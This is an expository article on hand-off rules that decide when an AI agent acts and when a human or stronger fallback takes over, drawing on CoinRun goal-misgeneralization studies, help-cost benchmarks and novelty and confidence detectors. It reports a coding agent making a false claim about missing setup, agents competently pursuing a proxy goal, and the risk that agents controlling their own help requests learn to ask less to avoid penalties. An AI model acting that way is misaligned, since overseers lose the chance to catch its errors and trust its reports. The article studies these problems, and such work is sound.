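# When an AI agent should keep control and when it should hand over to a human

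## An agent that acts and a human who can take over

A hand-off rule determines, during a task, whether the agent or the fallback controls the next step. The agent is an autonomous system that acts by default. The fallback is a human, or a stronger system in a human's place, standing by to take over. Engineers have long studied how to divide control between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for controlling underwater machines from a distance. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes that decision rules from research on shared autonomy could govern when a present-day software agent acts, asks for information, seeks authorization or gives control back.

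In one recorded session on the Azure SDK for Java, a code library, a coding agent tried to open a script at the wrong path, although its own earlier search had found the right one, and the read failed. It later reported that a piece of setup was missing, although it had already inspected source code that contained it. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) uses this session to ask whether, after the failed read, a person should take over, check the agent's later claims more closely, or leave it alone, and when the agent should get control back after a takeover. A supervisor who stepped in at every failed file read would end up doing much of the work by hand, but never stepping in might have meant acting on the false report.

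Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, give the arrangement a compact formal shape. Two policies share one body, which may be a robot or a character in a video game. A policy is a mapping from the current state of the world to probabilities over actions. Write πᵃ for the agent's policy and πᶠ for the fallback's. At step t the world is in state sₜ, and the hand-off rule μ makes a two-way choice:

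xₜ ∼ μ(sₜ, zₜ), where xₜ is either "agent" or "fallback".

The body then executes an action aₜ drawn from πᵃ(sₜ) in the first case and from πᶠ(sₜ) in the second. The term zₜ stands for numbers taken from the agent's internal computation, such as its action probabilities. The fallback provides no such numbers to the rule, because nobody can read a human's reasoning directly, and the internals of a proprietary AI system may be just as inaccessible. Since μ chooses again at every step, it also determines when the agent resumes control. Danesh and colleagues present this as an improvement on earlier work, in which the agent could yield control but couldn't ask for it back.

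In the literature, the agent is also called a "novice" or "weak agent", the fallback an "expert", "mentor" or "supervisor", and the hand-off rule a "coordination", "switching" or "gating" policy.

### Four ways to share control

Three other arrangements look similar but have different drawbacks. In one, the human approves every action. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) describes an "advisory tier" of actions that an agent may propose but not execute until a human agrees. Another tier, for read-only operations and computations that need few resources, requires no review. If the advisory tier covered everything, the agent could go no faster than a person can read. Many systems ask for approval only some of the time. At the "approver" level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the agent involves its user when it encounters a failure or a high-risk state, or when an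 action needs consent. This is close to a hand-off rule, because something other than the human determines when the human gets involved.

Alternatively, the human alone decides when to step in. Roboticists call this "human-gated" control and contrast it with "robot-gated" control, in which the robot asks for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) points out that a human-gated system requires the supervisor to monitor the robot continuously. Even if she intervenes on only two steps in a hundred, she has to watch all hundred. Robot-gated control frees her attention for other things, but she must trust the robot, or a rule built on top of it, to detect trouble.

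In blending, the human and the robot both issue commands at every moment instead of taking turns. The robot executes a weighted mix, u = (1 − w)·uₕ + w·uᵣ, where uₕ is the human's command, uᵣ is the robot's, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. In *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (2025), w rises with the robot's confidence about what the user is trying to do, and the designers cap it at 0.8 so that the user always keeps some influence. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) notes that handing over is mathematically a special case of blending in which the weight jumps between 0 and 1.

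In practice, blending the agent's and the human's actions differs from handing over control when actions are discrete, because discrete actions can't be averaged. Half of "jump left" plus half of "jump right" is not a move in a game, and halves of two different file edits don't make an edit. One can average the two parties' action probabilities instead, but drawing an action from that average amounts to a crude hand-off rule in which a weighted coin toss decides who acts.

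| Arrangement | Who or what decides when the human acts | What the body executes | What the human does otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-off rule | The rule, at each step | The agent's action or the fallback's | Other work, until called |
| Approval of every action | Fixed in advance: the human reviews each step | The agent's proposal, once accepted | Nothing else |
| Human-gated takeover | The human | The agent's action, unless the human steps in | Watches |
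| Blending | A weighting function | A mix of both commands | Keeps steering |

Real systems combine an agent that acts with a human who can take over. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), for example, the agent chooses at each state whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee.

### CoinRun

Much of the evidence on hand-off rules comes from simple games, where researchers can run thousands of attempts and know exactly what counts as success. The most useful one here is CoinRun, a two-dimensional platform game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are fixed and moving obstacles that kill the character on contact. *Leveraging Procedural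 Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) lists the obstacles in a later version as saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms. The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and has seven distinct actions.

An episode is one attempt at a level. It ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 steps. Cobbe and colleagues say a near-perfect run takes 50 to 500 steps, depending on the level. After each action, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training adjusts the agent's policy to increase the total reward over an episode. In the later version, reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and everything else gives 0, so an episode scores either 10 or 0. A program generates an almost endless supply of levels, so memorizing a route doesn't help the agent.

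Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random accessible spot. Such a difference between training conditions and conditions of use is called a distribution shift. The rules, controls and reward stayed the same. The agents still dodged the enemies and cleared the jumps, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

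"Move right" describes this behaviour better than "get the coin". When the experimenters made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept going right in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, so the wall was not its target either. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the coin experiment and then made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been hitting the coin by accident on its way to the end. In the experiment by Langosco and colleagues, however, the coin may have had a small influence, because their agent missed it less often than a policy blind to it would have.

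### Goal misgeneralization and proxy features

This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs from it in use. A proxy feature is a feature that went with reward in training and that the agent relies on instead of the intended goal. In CoinRun, the proxy feature is the rightward direction.

The word "competently" separates this failure from ordinary breakdown. Shah and colleagues show both in a single agent, which learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they swapped the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed that bot around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralization,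 and it did more damage than standing still would have. Goal misgeneralization also differs from specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing. The rewards for the spheres and the coin were correct throughout, but more than one goal fitted the training experience.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for goal misgeneralization. It compares two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. The first is that a goal-pursuing policy produced it, with probability p_agt(τ). The second is that a "device", a table from observations to actions, produced it, with probability p_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization occurs if reward in the new environment is low but p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. They tried the test on artificial trajectories in a small grid world. It gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to trajectories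 that walked efficiently to the wrong square, and 0.07 to trajectories that wandered at random. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger worlds, so in most experiments researchers identify goal misgeneralization by watching what the agent does.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why training can leave the proxy in place. A level is "distinguishing" if an agent that pursues the proxy there can lose a substantial part of its reward. Suppose a share p of the training levels are distinguishing, and the total reward in each level is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most p. Training never finds the exact optimum, but stops within a small margin ε of it. If p is no larger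 than ε, the proxy-pursuing agent already counts as fully trained.

This proves that the failure can happen, not that it will. The number of distinguishing levels needed to prevent it has to be found by experiment. In CoinRun, placing coins randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. In a maze game from the same experiments, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

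It is also hard to predict which feature an agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem, following colour over shape, 89% of the time. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape tended to matter more than colour. The agents' choices between unfamiliar objects were also consistent enough that a simple ranking of the objects predicted about 90% of the pairwise preferences held out from the fit. An agent outside its training distribution may therefore look purposeful, without the erratic behaviour that would warn an observer.

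The problem can occur without a game or a neural network. Shah and colleagues give the example of an assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. It looks for weights on price, stops and night travel that explain those choices. The user's real weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, stops most of all. In both past choices, she took the only non-stop flight on offer. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 explain those choices equally well, and an assistant that learns them will look for expensive night flights.

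### Adding the fallback

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent that acts on its own but can ask for help. The agent learned CoinRun with the coin at the far right, then played levels with the coin elsewhere. When it asked for help, a second policy, trained on the moved coins, supplied the action for that step. The help rate is the share of steps on which the agent asked. If the second policy acts on 20 steps of a 200-step episode, the help rate is 10% and the agent's share of control is 90%. Danesh and colleagues also use CoinRun, but they change the difficulty of the levels rather than the position of the coin, so results from the two experiments are not interchangeable.

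Work on this arrangement addresses two questions: how much control the agent should keep when each step of help incurs a query cost, and whether the agent, or a rule based on its internal numbers, can detect when the features the agent learned have stopped serving the goal. Detecting this may be hard. In a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along, for example, the best time to ask for help is before the agent passes the coin, when it is still running and jumping as well as it did in training.

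## Why a rule that leaves the agent mostly in control can be better

On most steps of a CoinRun level, it makes little difference whether the agent or the fallback is in control. On an open stretch of floor, both would run right, so a person who took over there would not improve the result. But just before a coin that the agent is about to run past, the choice can decide the whole episode. If the steps that matter are rare, a rule can get most of the benefit of the fallback while seldom using it. How seldom depends on how much help would improve the outcome at each step and how much of a burden it is to provide.

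### The test at each step

Let V(s, agent) be the total reward to expect from state s until the end of the episode if the agent acts now, and let V(s, fallback) be the same quantity if the fallback acts now. In both cases the hand-off rule chooses who acts on all later steps, and the totals are net of whatever that later help costs. Let c be the query cost, the amount subtracted for using the fallback on the present step. The rule should hand over only when

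V(s, fallback) − V(s, agent) > c.

The test software that Danesh and colleagues built wraps each game and replaces its ordinary moves with a choice between letting the agent act and letting the fallback act. The inequality is the usual condition for optimal play in such a two-move game. If a rule satisfies it in every state, no other way of assigning control earns more on average.

Suppose that reaching the coin is worth 10 and that c is 0.05. Leaving aside any effect on later help, a step of help is then worthwhile if it raises the chance of reaching the coin by more than half a percentage point. That is a small increase, but on open floor even a perfect player's help doesn't provide it, because the agent would have made the same move.

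The inequality includes neither the fallback's general skill nor the agent's confidence. Help adds nothing when the agent is torn between two jumps that would both work, but it adds the whole reward when the agent would otherwise run past a coin without hesitation. A rule in use rarely has access to either V, and the value of handing over depends on how the fallback would play in situations where the rule may have no record of its play. The inequality is therefore more useful for judging rules than for building them.

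### A price for help

Comparing whole rules requires a score that counts both reward and help. Danesh and colleagues supply one with a benchmark of simulated games and robot tasks, each with a simulated fallback. Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *YRC-Bench*, the journal version of the work, give the motive: expert assistance is costly, so the central challenge is to determine when to consult the expert. The net reward on step t is

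rₜ(α) = R(sₜ, aₜ) − α · R̄ · hₜ,

where R(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward from the environment, and hₜ is 1 if the fallback acts on that step and 0 if the agent does. R̄ is the fallback's average reward per step. To find it, one lets the fallback play alone in the test environment for many episodes and divides its mean total reward by its mean episode length. The user sets α between 0 and 1. At α = 0 help is free. At α = 1 a step of help costs as much as the fallback earns on an average step, so a rule that always defers ends up with about zero. The query cost c in the inequality is α · R̄. Tying it to R̄ gives α a similar meaning in games with very different reward scales.

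Danesh and colleagues print the formula without the factor hₜ. Taken literally, it would penalize the agent for help even on steps where it had none. But they describe the subtraction as the cost of querying the expert, so it should apply only on steps where the fallback acts.

Over an episode, a rule that earns reward G from the environment and uses n steps of help has a net reward of G − α · R̄ · n. For a fixed rule, the net reward is linear in α. It equals G when α = 0, where help carries no penalty, and the more help the rule uses, the faster it falls as α increases.

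In a game like CoinRun where success is worth 10 and every episode lasts 100 steps, a fallback that always succeeds earns 10 per episode, so R̄ is 0.1. The agent alone succeeds in 60% of episodes and earns 6 on average. A mixed rule hands over on 10 steps in each episode, a help rate of 10%, and succeeds 90% of the time.

| Who acts | Steps of help | Net reward at α = 0 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 1 | Area from α = 0 to 1 |
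|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback always | 100 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Mixed rule | 10 | 9 | 8.5 | 8 | 8.5 |
| Agent always | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Full deference scores higher than the mixed rule when help carries no penalty (α = 0). The two rules score the same when 10 − 10α = 9 − α, or α = 1/9. Above that value the mixed rule scores higher, even though it fails one time in ten and the fallback never fails.

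The mixed rule does better because some steps of help are more useful than others. Its ten steps of help raise the reward from 6 to 9, or 0.3 per step. Handing over the other ninety adds only 1 more, about 0.011 per step. At α = 0.5, each step of help carries a penalty of 0.05, so the gain per step is six times the penalty for the first ten and less than a quarter of it for the other ninety. A help rate of 10% can be enough, as in this example, but an actual rule still has to find the steps where help is most useful.

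Users will differ in how much they value the fallback's time, so Danesh and colleagues summarize each rule by the area under the line that plots its net reward against α. They estimate this area from six values of α, evenly spaced from 1/6 to 1, with 1,600 episodes at each. They then draw 256 episodes at random for each value, compute the area from the means, and repeat this 1,000 times to get an average and a measure of its uncertainty.

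The area is convenient for ranking methods, but it builds in an assumption about α. In the example, the agent alone scores 6 and full deference scores 5, so the area ranks an agent that fails four times in ten above full deference, which never fails. Full deference beats the mixed rule only when α is below 1/9, so it would lose to that rule at all six of the values used. Someone with a fairly good idea of her own α should look at the net reward at that value and ignore the area.

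The formula also penalizes every step of help equally, although Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that the real burden may vary with context and time. For instance, ten scattered steps get the same penalty as ten in a row, though ten interruptions would bother most people more than one.

### Reasons to keep the help rate low

The simplest reason to leave the agent mostly in control is that human time is scarce. A person who is helping one robot isn't helping another, and Danesh and colleagues mention the mental burden of frequent queries and the fees professionals charge. If each agent asks for help less often, one person can support more of them, as long as they don't all need help at once.

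A second reason is that the agent acts better than the fallback in some states, where V(s, fallback) − V(s, agent) is negative. This would hold even if asking for help carried no penalty. Suppose a task has two independent stages. The agent succeeds at the first 95% of the time and at the second 60%, while the fallback succeeds 80% and 95% of the time. The agent alone then completes 57% of attempts and the fallback alone 76%, but a rule that gives each stage to whoever is better at it completes 90%. Oracle rules, which researchers train with the real fallback in the test environment, have sometimes outscored the fallback alone.

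Help can also get in the way of learning. An agent still in training may come to rely on a human who steps in whenever a task gets difficult, and never learn to manage alone. This reason is harder to weigh than the others, because many agents also learn from help during training, and ending it too early can hold them back.

### Time spent helping and time spent recovering

In robotics, both human help and failures can be measured in human time. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2020) considers a robot that attempts a task many times. Before each attempt, the system chooses between a human steering the robot by remote control and an autonomous controller. A demonstration by the human counts as 1 unit of human time, and a failure, after which someone has to recover the robot, counts as 5. One of the autonomous controllers learns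 from the demonstrations and its own attempts, so the right choice changes over time.

The system predicts each controller's chance of success, p, from earlier episodes that passed through similar states, and computes the prediction's uncertainty, σ. For the controller that is still learning, it uses only the last 50 episodes. The estimated cost of an autonomous attempt is 5 · (1 − p − βσ), where β sets how optimistic the system is about controllers it knows little about. (Rigter and colleagues call this weight α, but it is unrelated to the α above.) They assume that the human always succeeds, so asking costs exactly 1. The system should therefore ask whenever p + βσ is below 0.8. This applies the earlier inequality to whole episodes. The human's advantage is the expected cost of the failure she prevents, and it has to exceed the cost of her demonstration.

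The threshold would be about 0.67 if the penalty for failure were 3, and about 0.86 if it were 7. In simulations of a robot arm pushing a block across a table, the human steered more episodes as the penalty rose, as expected: 281 of 1,200 at a penalty of 3, 332 at 5 and 421 at 7.

The table gives average costs for two simulated tasks with a failure cost of 5. The first row is calculated by assuming that the human never fails. In "human first, then learner", the human steers a fixed number of episodes at the start and the learning controller does the rest. The "extra controller" is ready-made and can already do some of the episodes.

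| Method | Block pushing, 1,200 episodes: steered by human | Total cost | Navigation, 400 episodes: steered by human | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human always | 1,200 | 1,200 | 400 | 400 |
| Learner alone, no demonstrations | 0 | 4,947 | 0 | 1,811 |
| Human first, then learner | 400 | 934 | 130 | 349 |
| Choice by predicted cost, β = 1 | 332 | 820 | 110 | 366 |
| Choice by predicted cost, β = 2 | 220 | 758 | 67 | 438 |
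| Choice by predicted cost, β = 1, with extra controller | 197 | 746 | 57 | 433 |

In block pushing, never asking the human was by far the worst policy, but the method that took the least human time used the human in only 16% of episodes. About 110 attempts failed under this method, yet it still took 38% less human time than having the human steer every episode.

The result was the opposite in navigation, where a wheeled robot had to pass through a gap. The two methods with the lowest help rates, apart from the learner that never asked, took more human time than having the human do everything. The best result came from giving 130 demonstrations at the start. Rigter and colleagues suggest that the robot could learn this simpler task from demonstrations alone, so providing many of them early produced a good controller sooner. Early help also trained the robot, so the methods that used less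 of it had more failures later.

The comparison was also run on a real robot that had to drive through a partly closed door, with one run of 400 episodes for each method. The human gave 142 demonstrations in both runs. With each demonstration costing 1 and each failure 5, choosing between robot and human by predicted cost led to a total of 442, against 517 when all the demonstrations came first. The robot failed 60 times instead of 75 with the same amount of help, which suggests that choosing the moments well matters, though one run per method is thin evidence. Both totals are above the 400 that a faultless human would have cost, so over this many episodes the robot had not yet made up for the cost of its training. The totals might also differ if the human made mistakes, or if a failure could not be put right at a cost of 5.

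### Weaning the agent off help

In those experiments the agent's dependence fell as a by-product of learning. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, make it an explicit aim. They train a simulated self-driving car with a human mentor, on the model of a driving school: the learner drives, and the instructor takes the wheel when she sees danger. The training looks for a policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible on average:

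Q̂(s, a) + H(π) − Qᴱˣ(s, aᴬⱽ) − Qᴵᴹ(s, aᴬⱽ).

The first term is a learned estimate of how well an action agrees with the mentor's wishes, used instead of a hand-written reward. When the mentor takes over, training raises the estimate for her action and lowers it for the action she overrode. H(π) is the entropy of the policy, which is larger when the car tries a wider range of actions. The last term is the predicted disturbance to the vehicles behind. The takeover penalty, Qᴱˣ, represents the burden of the mentor's interventions. Subtracting it favours actions that don't lead to a takeover, which reduces the mentor's workload and the car's reliance on her demonstrations.

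Huang and colleagues report safer driving and more efficient learning than with the methods they used for comparison, but those results are for the whole system, of which the penalty is only one part. They also tried two takeover strategies and found that denser takeovers trained the car more effectively, so reducing the mentor's workload may slow the car's learning. They assume, too, that the mentor rarely makes an unsafe move after taking over and rarely misses a dangerous one by the car.

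How fast should help decline? Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, let the training process work this out. Their fallback is an existing controller, possibly a mediocre one, that helps a new agent learn. They divide each episode into blocks of 100 steps. At the start of a block, a weighted coin toss gives the whole block to the fallback with probability λ and otherwise to the agent. Training adjusts λ along with the agent's policy. Apart from discounting, which gives later blocks less weight, λ moves in the direction of

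average of [V(s, fallback) − V(s, agent)] − price,

where each V now refers to handing over the next block, and the average runs over the states in which blocks begin. This is the step-by-step criterion with the states pooled. The fallback's share rises only while its blocks earn more than the agent's by a margin greater than the price. As the agent improves, the margin shrinks, and eventually λ falls to zero.

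The penalty is necessary because once the agent has caught up with the fallback, the difference between the two is zero and nothing else pushes λ down. When Affinita and colleagues removed the penalty, λ stayed above zero on 13 of 25 tasks in which simulated bodies learn to move or balance, and this held performance at the fallback's level. As they raised the penalty from zero to the highest value they tried, the fallback dropped out earlier, going from an average of 17.4 million training steps to 0.6 million, out of 20 million. The agents did best with a penalty in between, because the highest ones removed the fallback before it had helped much.

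The fallback was also withdrawn sooner when it was worse. In one task, a cart has to swing a pole upright, and the fallback plans the cart's moves with a model of the cart and pole. λ reached zero after 9.8 million steps when the masses in the model were correct, and after 2.2 million when they were a tenth of the true values.

In a simulation of crossing a frozen lake full of holes, the fallback took the shortest route, ignored how slippery the ice was, and never reached the other side. An agent that trained with this fallback kept the general route but learned to avoid the holes, and it got across in 98.5% of episodes. An agent that trained without any fallback never left the start. A poor fallback can therefore help at first and hinder later. A rule that kept deferring to this one would have led the agent into the holes.

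These experiments test how much help to use but not when to use it, since the coin toss ignores the state. All the fallbacks were also programs, so asking for help didn't burden a person. More importantly, Affinita and colleagues remove the fallback based on a comparison in the training environment. If every coin in CoinRun were at the right-hand end during training, the agent would soon match the fallback, λ would go to zero, and the fallback would be gone by the time someone moved the coin.

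### When few requests are a bad sign

The moved coin is the main reason not to treat a low help rate as good in itself. Suppose an agent relies on going right and reaches only 20% of the moved coins. If it never asks for help, it nets 2 at every value of α, while full deference nets 10 − 10α, which is higher until α reaches 0.8. The agent's help rate is zero, but so is the help rate of an agent that doesn't need help, and only their rewards differ. Help rates are therefore worth comparing only between rules that earn about the same reward.

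It also matters who decides when the human acts. In the driving-school arrangement, the mentor watches all the time, so a fall in takeovers is some evidence that she is satisfied with the car's driving. Under a hand-off rule, nobody has to be watching, so few requests may mean either that the agent is doing well or that the rule has failed to detect problems. If training penalises help and the mentor alone decides when to take over, the car can reduce the penalty only by driving in a way she accepts. An agent that controls its own requests can also reduce the penalty by asking for help less often, and training may well favour that unless the task reward falls noticeably as a result.

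Average reward can hide the problem too. If it measures only whether the task came out right, a lucky guess scores the same as a justified decision not to ask. *Hil-bench (human-in-loop Benchmark)* addresses this by planting obstacles in its tasks, such as missing or contradictory information, that an agent discovers only as it works. Its score is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of the agent's questions that concern a real obstacle, and recall, the share of obstacles that the agent asks about. This mean, 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall), is low if either one is low. For example, an agent that asks a single question about a real obstacle in a task with ten obstacles has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so its score is about 0.18.

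## Signals that tell the agent to hand over

A hand-off rule can rarely compare V(s, fallback) with V(s, agent) directly, so it computes a score from observable data and hands over when the score crosses a threshold. Confidence scores measure how strongly the agent favours one action. Novelty detectors measure how far the current input lies from the training data, and success estimates predict whether the agent will complete the task. Few of these signals include any information about the fallback, so using them mostly means assuming that the fallback will do better wherever the agent looks weak.

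### Confidence scores

An agent that chooses from a fixed list of actions usually computes one number for each action, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits ℓ₁, ℓ₂, … into probabilities, pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ). Danesh and colleagues compute five confidence scores from these numbers:

- Maximum probability: the largest pᵢ.
- Margin: the largest probability minus the second largest.
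- Negative entropy: Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. Entropy is the same sum with a minus sign in front. It is 0 when one action has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out.
- Maximum logit: the largest ℓᵢ.
- Energy score: ln Σ exp(ℓᵢ).

A higher value of any of the five counts as more confidence, and the rule hands over when the value is low. (The main text of the paper puts a minus sign in front of the energy score and the appendix leaves it out. Only the appendix version fits a rule that hands over at low values.)

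The table works these out for an agent with three actions: run right, jump right and stand still.

| | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 3, 1, 0 | 1, −1, −2 | 3, 3, 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 |
| Maximum probability | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Margin | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Entropy | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Maximum logit | 3 | 1 | 3 |
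| Energy score | 3.17 | 1.17 | 3.72 |

States A and B have the same probabilities because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Maximum probability, margin and entropy are therefore the same in both states, but the maximum logit and the energy score are much lower in B. In state C, running and jumping have similar probabilities. All the probability-based scores rate C as the least confident state, but its energy score is the highest of the three. Depending on which score it uses, the agent might therefore ask for help in B but not in C, or the reverse.

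Trinh and colleagues also tried the probability and the logit of the action the agent drew. Because the draw is random, these can be low even when the agent strongly favours another action. If the agent gives "stand still" a probability of 0.04 and happens to draw it, that low probability triggers a request, while the maximum probability does not.

All of these scores measure how the agent ranks its own actions, not whether the ranking is right. They can therefore be low when two jumps would both work, and high when the agent runs past a coin.

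### From a score to a threshold

A maximum probability of 0.6 may be low for one agent and normal for another, so one fixed threshold won't suit every agent. Trinh and colleagues instead run the agent on training levels, record its maximum probability at every step, and use a percentile of those values as the threshold. Suppose that ten training steps had maximum probabilities of 0.35, 0.48, 0.62, 0.71, 0.80, 0.84, 0.90, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99. Two of the ten are below 0.62, so 0.62 is at about the 20th percentile. With that threshold, the agent would ask for help in state C, where its maximum probability is 0.49, and continue alone in states A and B.

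A percentile threshold makes the help rate easy to set, but the agent doesn't ask less often when it needs less help. Even on the training levels, which it has mastered, an agent with a threshold at the 20th percentile asks for help on 20% of steps. When Trinh and colleagues moved the coins, a threshold at the pth percentile again gave a help rate very close to p%. The distribution of the agent's scores must therefore have been similar to that in training, although its behaviour no longer served the goal.

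Danesh and colleagues use the same construction with 64 training runs and try every tenth percentile from 0 to 100 as the threshold. They keep the one that yields the most reward in a test before deployment. This test requires stand-ins for the fallback and the conditions of use.

### Novelty detectors

A novelty detector leaves the agent's preferences aside and scores the input. Both groups use Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), which Ruff and colleagues introduced in 2018. A neural network φ maps each input x to a point in a space of features. Training adjusts the network so that the points for the training data crowd as closely as possible around a fixed centre m, which means making

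(1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − m‖²

small over the n training inputs. The result is a tight sphere with ordinary inputs inside it. For a new input, the score is the distance from φ(x) to m. If nearly all the training data lie within a distance of 1 and a new image lands at 5, the detector marks it as novel.

Because a high score now signals trouble, the agent hands over when the score is above the threshold, and a higher percentile gives fewer requests. One passage in the appendix of Danesh and colleagues mistakenly reverses this rule, which would trigger the fallback in the most familiar states. Danesh and colleagues space their candidate thresholds evenly between the smallest and largest training distances, so one very unusual training state could stretch the range and leave most candidates too high to trigger a handover.

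The designer also has to choose the detector's input. The raw image contains everything on the screen, much of it irrelevant. The coin occupies very few pixels in CoinRun, and Trinh and colleagues suspect that the backgrounds, ground colours and monsters make it hard to detect. Another option is to use the agent's internal features, such as the output of the network's second-to-last layer, which are more compact and closer to what the agent uses to choose its moves. But if the agent didn't need to represent the coin separately from the right-hand wall during training, its features may not change when the coin moves, and a detector that uses only those features then can't react. Danesh and colleagues tried the raw image, the internal features, the action probabilities and every combination of the three.

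Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would not measure whether the agent needs help. A game level with a new background colour may be far from the training data but no harder to play. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) compares detectors that use a network's features with detectors that use its confidence on medical images. The feature-based detectors were better at identifying unfamiliar images, partly because unfamiliar artefacts did not always make the network less certain. However, the confidence-based detectors were better at identifying the network's errors. Errors matter more for a hand-off rule, so a detector that is better at identifying unfamiliar inputs could be the worse choice.

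The medical study recommends looking for ways to combine the two. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They argue that neither high uncertainty nor a large distance in feature space is the same thing as an unfamiliar input, so detectors that treat them as the same make errors that no tuning can remove. Bigger models, more data and hybrids of features and logits did not solve the problem in their tests. But they were studying the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and a hybrid that fails at that could still be useful for predicting mistakes.

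### Estimates of success

A more direct approach is to predict whether the agent will succeed. *ThriftyDAgger*, which roboticists at Berkeley published in 2021, combines such a prediction with a novelty score. The robot first learns to imitate a human from recorded demonstrations. It then attempts the task, hands over at difficult moments, and adds the human's corrections to its training data.

To measure novelty, the method trains several copies of the robot's policy, each on a different random sample of the human's data. The copies should propose similar movements in familiar states. The novelty score is the variance of their proposals, averaged over the components of the movement.

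To measure risk, it trains a function Q(s, a) to estimate the chance of reaching the goal if the robot takes action a in state s and then continues on its own. The training target is 1 if s is a goal state. Otherwise it is γ · Q(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state, a′ is the robot's action there, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Q therefore falls slightly with each extra step needed to reach the goal. With γ = 0.99, if the robot is certain to reach the goal in ten steps, Q = 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. The risk is 1 − Q, and the robot hands over when either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.

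The risk estimate is meant to detect bottlenecks, which are familiar states that require precision. In the main experiment, a simulated robot must pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder. Every demonstration includes the ring meeting the cylinder, so the state isn't novel, but a small error there wedges the ring against the side. The novelty signal covers states so unlike the training data that the risk estimate can't be trusted.

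The user supplies a budget b, the share of steps on which the robot may start a request. The novelty threshold is the value that a share b of the robot's past states exceeded, and the risk threshold is set the same way. With b = 0.01, both are 99th percentiles. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that thresholds of this kind control how often the robot asks, so the value of the requests depends on how accurate the novelty and risk estimates are.

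The human can also help more than the nominal 1% budget suggests. Each signal has its own 1%, and in the ring task novelty triggered a hand-over on 1.15% of steps and risk on 0.79%, almost 2% together. More importantly, the budget counts only the start of each intervention, not its length. In successful training episodes, the human took an average of 43.6 actions and the robot 60.0, so the human took 42% of the actions.

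The table gives the results for the ring task. All methods began with 30 demonstrations, and those with interventions then had 10,000 steps of practice. The figures for human actions are averages over successful training episodes.

| What triggers a hand-over | Human actions per episode | Success alone, after training | Success with help, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | – | 24 of 100 | – |
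| Predicted disagreement with the human | 19.8 | 24 of 100 | 17 of 20 |
| The same, with longer interventions | 13.2 | 48 of 100 | 11 of 20 |
| The human's own judgement | 20.3 | 57 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Risk only | 35.1 | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 7.8 | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |
| Novelty or risk (*ThriftyDAgger*) | 43.6 | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |

The robot trained with both signals did better alone than the one whose human supervisor chose when to step in. It also received more than twice as many human actions per episode, so the timing of handovers can't explain the whole difference. The amount of help doesn't fully explain the results either, since the robot with only the risk signal received 35.1 actions and succeeded 49 times.

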